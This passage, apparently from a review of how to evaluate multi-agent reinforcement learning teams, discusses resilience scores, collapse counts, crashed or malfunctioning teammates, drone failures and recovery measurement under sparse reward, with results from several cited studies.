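| Resilience score | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 0.274 ± 0.293 |

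Agents that moved at random exhausted the apples every time, while ordinary PPO agents did so only half the time. Average consumption barely reflected this difference, since the PPO agents ate only 15% more apples than the random agents, or about half a standard deviation.

Averaged over the episode, the mixed-reward and ordinary PPO agents both ate about 1.2 apples per 100 steps, and the random agents ate 1.9. So the mixed-reward agents ate more in total mainly because their apples lasted longer, and a short test might have ranked the random agents first.

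The collapse count is also more informative here than the resilience score. The difference in resilience between the mixed-reward and ordinary PPO agents wasn't significant, but the difference in collapses, 12% against 50%, is far too large to be chance across these episodes. (This applies to the agents they trained, not to the training methods in general.)

The table can't show how many of these collapses the disruption caused. A greedy group may also exhaust its apples in an undisrupted episode, so its collapse isn't necessarily a failure to recover. Running the same groups without the disruption would give a baseline collapse rate to subtract.

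The researchers also found that some learned rewards produced high resilience scores by making agents eat very little. They rejected those versions and chose one that also did well on consumption and collapses. The idle group showed the same problem, which is a good reason never to select a policy on resilience alone.

### Losing a teammate

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of two teams that both succeed under normal conditions but respond differently when an agent crashes. Two agents on a grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons, and each sees only its own position. A team trained with QMIX and a team trained with occasional crashes both manage this when neither agent crashes. If one agent stops working, the remaining QMIX agent touches the nearest button and then wanders, while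 the remaining agent from the team trained with crashes goes on to touch the second button.

That agent can't see its partner, so it can't know that the partner has crashed. It has presumably learned to touch both buttons regardless, as a precaution, not in response to the crash. The crash also happens before the episode begins, so the test measures how well the team copes without a member, not how it recovers from losing one midway.

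They found a similar pattern in StarCraft, where a crashed unit acts at random for the whole battle. On a map with eight friendly units, Zhao and colleagues measured these win rates over five training runs:

| Chance that each unit crashes | QMIX | QMIX trained with adaptive crash rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.1% |

With a 1% crash rate, only about 8% of battles have a crash, so the first row is close to an ordinary test and the methods look the same. With a 10% crash rate, 57% of battles have at least one crash, and the methods are almost ten points apart. The second method's settings came from a search for the best results, which probably raises its scores a little.

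de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, do remove agents midway. Their drones fly around collecting data from sensors on the ground, and at each step every drone has some chance of failing for good, though the simulator always keeps one working. They started two frozen policies with five drones each. One had trained with teams of varying size and the other only with teams of five, and neither had met a failure in training. As failures became more likely, the success rate of the policy trained with five drones fell sharply, while the other's stayed high.

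In the most extreme condition, all but one of the drones fail after the first step. The remaining drone then has to do nearly the whole job, which a policy that has practised with one drone can do. Survivors also get more information than most real teams would, because every drone knows which sensors still need a visit and a failed drone disappears from its teammates' observations immediately. If the survivors had to work out that a teammate was gone, training with varied team sizes might not be enough. Each result comes from a single training run.

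The study helpfully reports completion time alongside success rate, but it counts each failed mission as 500 seconds. One policy averaged 31.2 seconds with 99.60% success, and another averaged 36.2 seconds with 99.09%. About half of that five-second gap comes from the second policy's extra failures, since the averages for successful missions alone were roughly 29 and 32 seconds.

A fixed chance of failure per step also exposes slow teams to more failures than fast ones. Triggering the disruption at the same point in the task, such as when a robot picks up the key, is often fairer. Disrupting every team at the same step doesn't solve the problem, since one team may be nearly finished when another has barely begun.

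Watching episodes can show how a team reorganises. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a StarCraft battle in which one of eight units is disabled. By step 10, the weakened units have fallen back behind a healthier one. By step 20, the survivors are all firing at one enemy, and they go on to win. One battle doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests measures such as the number of steps until the survivors share a target.

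### A teammate that malfunctions during training

*Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (Pina and De Silva, 2025) examines what happens if an agent fails while the team is still learning. Four agents cut down 12 trees, and each tree needs one to four agents cutting at once. After 500,000 training steps, one agent starts acting at random. In one version it returns to normal at 800,000 steps, and in the other it never does.

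The team's reward dropped abruptly when the fault began. When the faulty agent returned to normal, every method resumed learning, and those that let agents send messages recovered faster. When the fault was permanent, none of the methods recovered, with or without messages. Pina and De Silva suggest that the agents kept trusting messages from the faulty teammate. That may be part of the reason, but the task also became harder. On average, a quarter of the trees need all four agents, and the team could then cut those only when the faulty agent wandered into the right place.

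To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could train a team from the start with one agent acting at random. If that team does no better, the original team had already adapted as well as the learning method allows. The same control is useful for frozen teams, because a permanent fault may make the old level of performance unreachable. In the two-robot building, for example, the task requires both robots at the door, so every team scores 0 after one robot breaks down permanently.

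### Seeing recovery when reward is sparse

A recovery curve needs a quantity that can change from step to step, such as the number of apples or the reward the drones earn for each sensor they reach. But the two robots get no reward until they finish, so their reward is 0 before, during and after a disruption. If the evaluator used that reward as the performance curve, $F$ and $G$ would both be 0 divided by 0.

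The return at the end of the episode shows only whether the team still finished in time. For example, a team with 20 steps to spare that loses 15 to a fault still scores 1, while a team with 10 steps to spare that loses 12 scores 0, even though it recovered faster.

With a simulator, an evaluator can at least measure how much a disruption lowers the success rate. They copy the simulation and the agents' memories just before and just after the disruption, then run each copy to the end 100 times with new random numbers. If 90% of runs from the first copy succeed and 60% from the second do, the disruption lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points.

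Repeating this at later steps won't show a recovery, though, because the 60% already includes every future in which the team recovers. Averaged over many episodes, the chance of success stays at 60% for the rest of the episode unless something else disturbs the team.

To track recovery, the evaluator needs a measure of progress towards the goal. For the two robots, the number of cells searched works well while they are looking for the key. Suppose the building has no key, Team A's robots each search one cell per step, and the evaluator stops the right-hand robot for ten steps after its fourth cell. The team would have searched all 20 cells by step 10 if undisturbed, but it has searched only 14 by that point and finishes at step 20. It falls up to six cells behind and recovers completely 16 steps after the fault began.

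The evaluator compares the disrupted episode with an undisturbed copy that has the same layout and random events, so that any difference between them comes from the fault. Once a robot has found the key, the evaluator should switch to measuring the key's distance from the door. A simpler option is to record when the team reaches each milestone, such as finding the key, bringing it to the door and having both robots there.

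*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated household robots controlled by language models. At each step, it records how much of the task is complete and how many of the required conditions hold. It also has a language model judge each step, to make up for sparse feedback. It then calculates a recovery cost, which adds up the extra planning, movement and risk from when a robot leaves its normal course until it recovers, relative to the amount of work that remained.

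Over 400 tasks, two of the ten systems had almost the same success rate, 56.3% for Reflexion and 55.8% for CoPAL. But Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9, a 4.8-fold difference. That difference would matter to an owner who pays for computing time or worries about wear. Despite its lower recovery cost, CoPAL used about 10% more simulation steps overall.

The paper doesn't say how many agents each system contains, but it describes the tasks as collaborative and mentions a central planner and "dual-wait" patterns, which suggests two robots under one planner. A central planner avoids much of the difficulty of a Dec-POMDP, where each agent must decide for itself what has gone wrong. The result is therefore a useful parallel but not direct evidence about teams with separate policies.

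Reports of recovery cost should also include the success rate. The system with the lowest recovery cost (6.5), ReAct, completed only 38.5% of its tasks.
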